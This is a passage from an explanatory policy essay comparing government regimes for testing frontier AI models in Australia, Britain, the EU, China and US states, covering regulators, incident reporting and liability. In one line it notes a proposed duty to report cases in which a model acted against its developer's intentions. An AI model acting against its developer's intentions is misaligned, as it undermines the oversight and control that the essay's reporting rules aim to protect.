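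Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports how Australia would divide the work. Developers would have to identify and manage serious risks. The AI Safety Institute, part of the government's industry department, would independently assess their models. The regulator could penalise companies that broke the rules, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly. Separating the institute from the regulator would keep the staff who run a test from also deciding the punishment. The separation would also matter because a department that wants to attract AI investment has some reason to be lenient with investors.

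The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that developers "have the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities, behaviours and emerging risks". It also warns that nobody, including the developers, yet knows the full extent of the risks. The review concludes that the government should work closely with developers but demand prompt and detailed information from them, with real consequences for harmful conduct.

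The review recommends considering compulsory safety reporting with fixed deadlines, including for cases in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. California's definition probably misses that kind of incident. Other recommendations would bring the government closer to the companies. Staff exchanges would help with the shortage of skilled testers. The review also recommends encouraging companies to set up research and training in Australia, which it expects to increase the government's leverage, but the government would then also have more to lose by offending them.

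The inquiry also suggested a new criminal offence for a company that develops a model that does harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would work like negligence, with a court deciding afterwards which tests a reasonable developer would have run.

The government has not set the plan's penalties or explained what an assessment would cover and whether a bad result could stop a release. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from. Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States might need hundreds. Australia could manage with fewer, especially if it could use other countries' results, but the models are just as hard to test.

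### Why Britain refuses

Britain has one of the most experienced government AI testers in the world but has decided not to give it legal powers. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty. His reason was that Britain might impose such a duty and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also doubted that one country's law could do much, because the leading developers are in the United States and China (also reported in Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said that making the risks go away is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

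Others in Britain disagree. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had recently called for testing before release to become the norm. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee that asked for METR's unredacted report, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Byrne is right that a country can legally regulate what a developer sells there without hosting the developer, just as it can set rules for brakes without having a car industry. Reynolds makes a better point about bargaining power, since a developer might skip a medium-sized market if the tests were slow or threatened to expose its secrets. Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, notes that British officials also fear a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American models.

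The danger may be smaller than Reynolds suggests, for two reasons. First, leading developers still sell in the EU, where refusing the AI Office access can bring a heavy fine. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and its powers are so new that no company has yet shown how it would respond to them in a hard case. Second, the voluntary access that Britain wants to protect is not secure, since Britain had no legal right to object when the White House asked developers in September to hold new models back.

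Australia faces the same risk with a smaller economy and has so far chosen the opposite course. Britain and Australia could reduce the risk by acting together. If they and the EU accepted the results of one shared test, a developer would need only one evaluation instead of three, and would lose access to all three markets if it refused. That would address Reynolds's complaint that no country can do this alone, but it would not help if the US government told American companies to refuse.

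### Whether the laws differ mainly over checking

The EU and China generally make developers test their systems, and differ mainly over who checks the work. California and New York State follow this pattern only loosely. They make a developer describe its tests and do what it said it would, but a developer can comply with very little testing. Colorado and Britain don't follow the pattern, and neither does New York City's hiring law, which makes the employer arrange the audit.

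The laws differ at least as much over whether a bad result has consequences. A Chinese chatbot that falls below the pass mark should not launch. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but only after someone has found the danger. In California, a developer could publish an alarming result and still release the model if its framework allowed it. Singhal's complaint that companies decide which risks are tolerable therefore applies fully to California but only partly to the EU, where the AI Office can reject a developer's judgment.

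Almost all the tests that legislators have made compulsory are capability evaluations, which developers were already running. Deployers in the EU have to monitor their systems, and some have to forecast harms, but none of the rules in the table requires anyone to run a trial of how nurses, recruiters or loan officers behave when they use an AI system. The rules also give no public body a standing duty to measure how AI affects a region's hospitals or a country's job market.

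Laws have done less about who pays outside evaluators and who picks them. Under the EU's code, the developer chooses any outside evaluators. Only government testing, whether by the AI Office or under Australia's proposed scheme, takes that choice away from the developer, and it requires skilled staff whom few governments have managed to hire.
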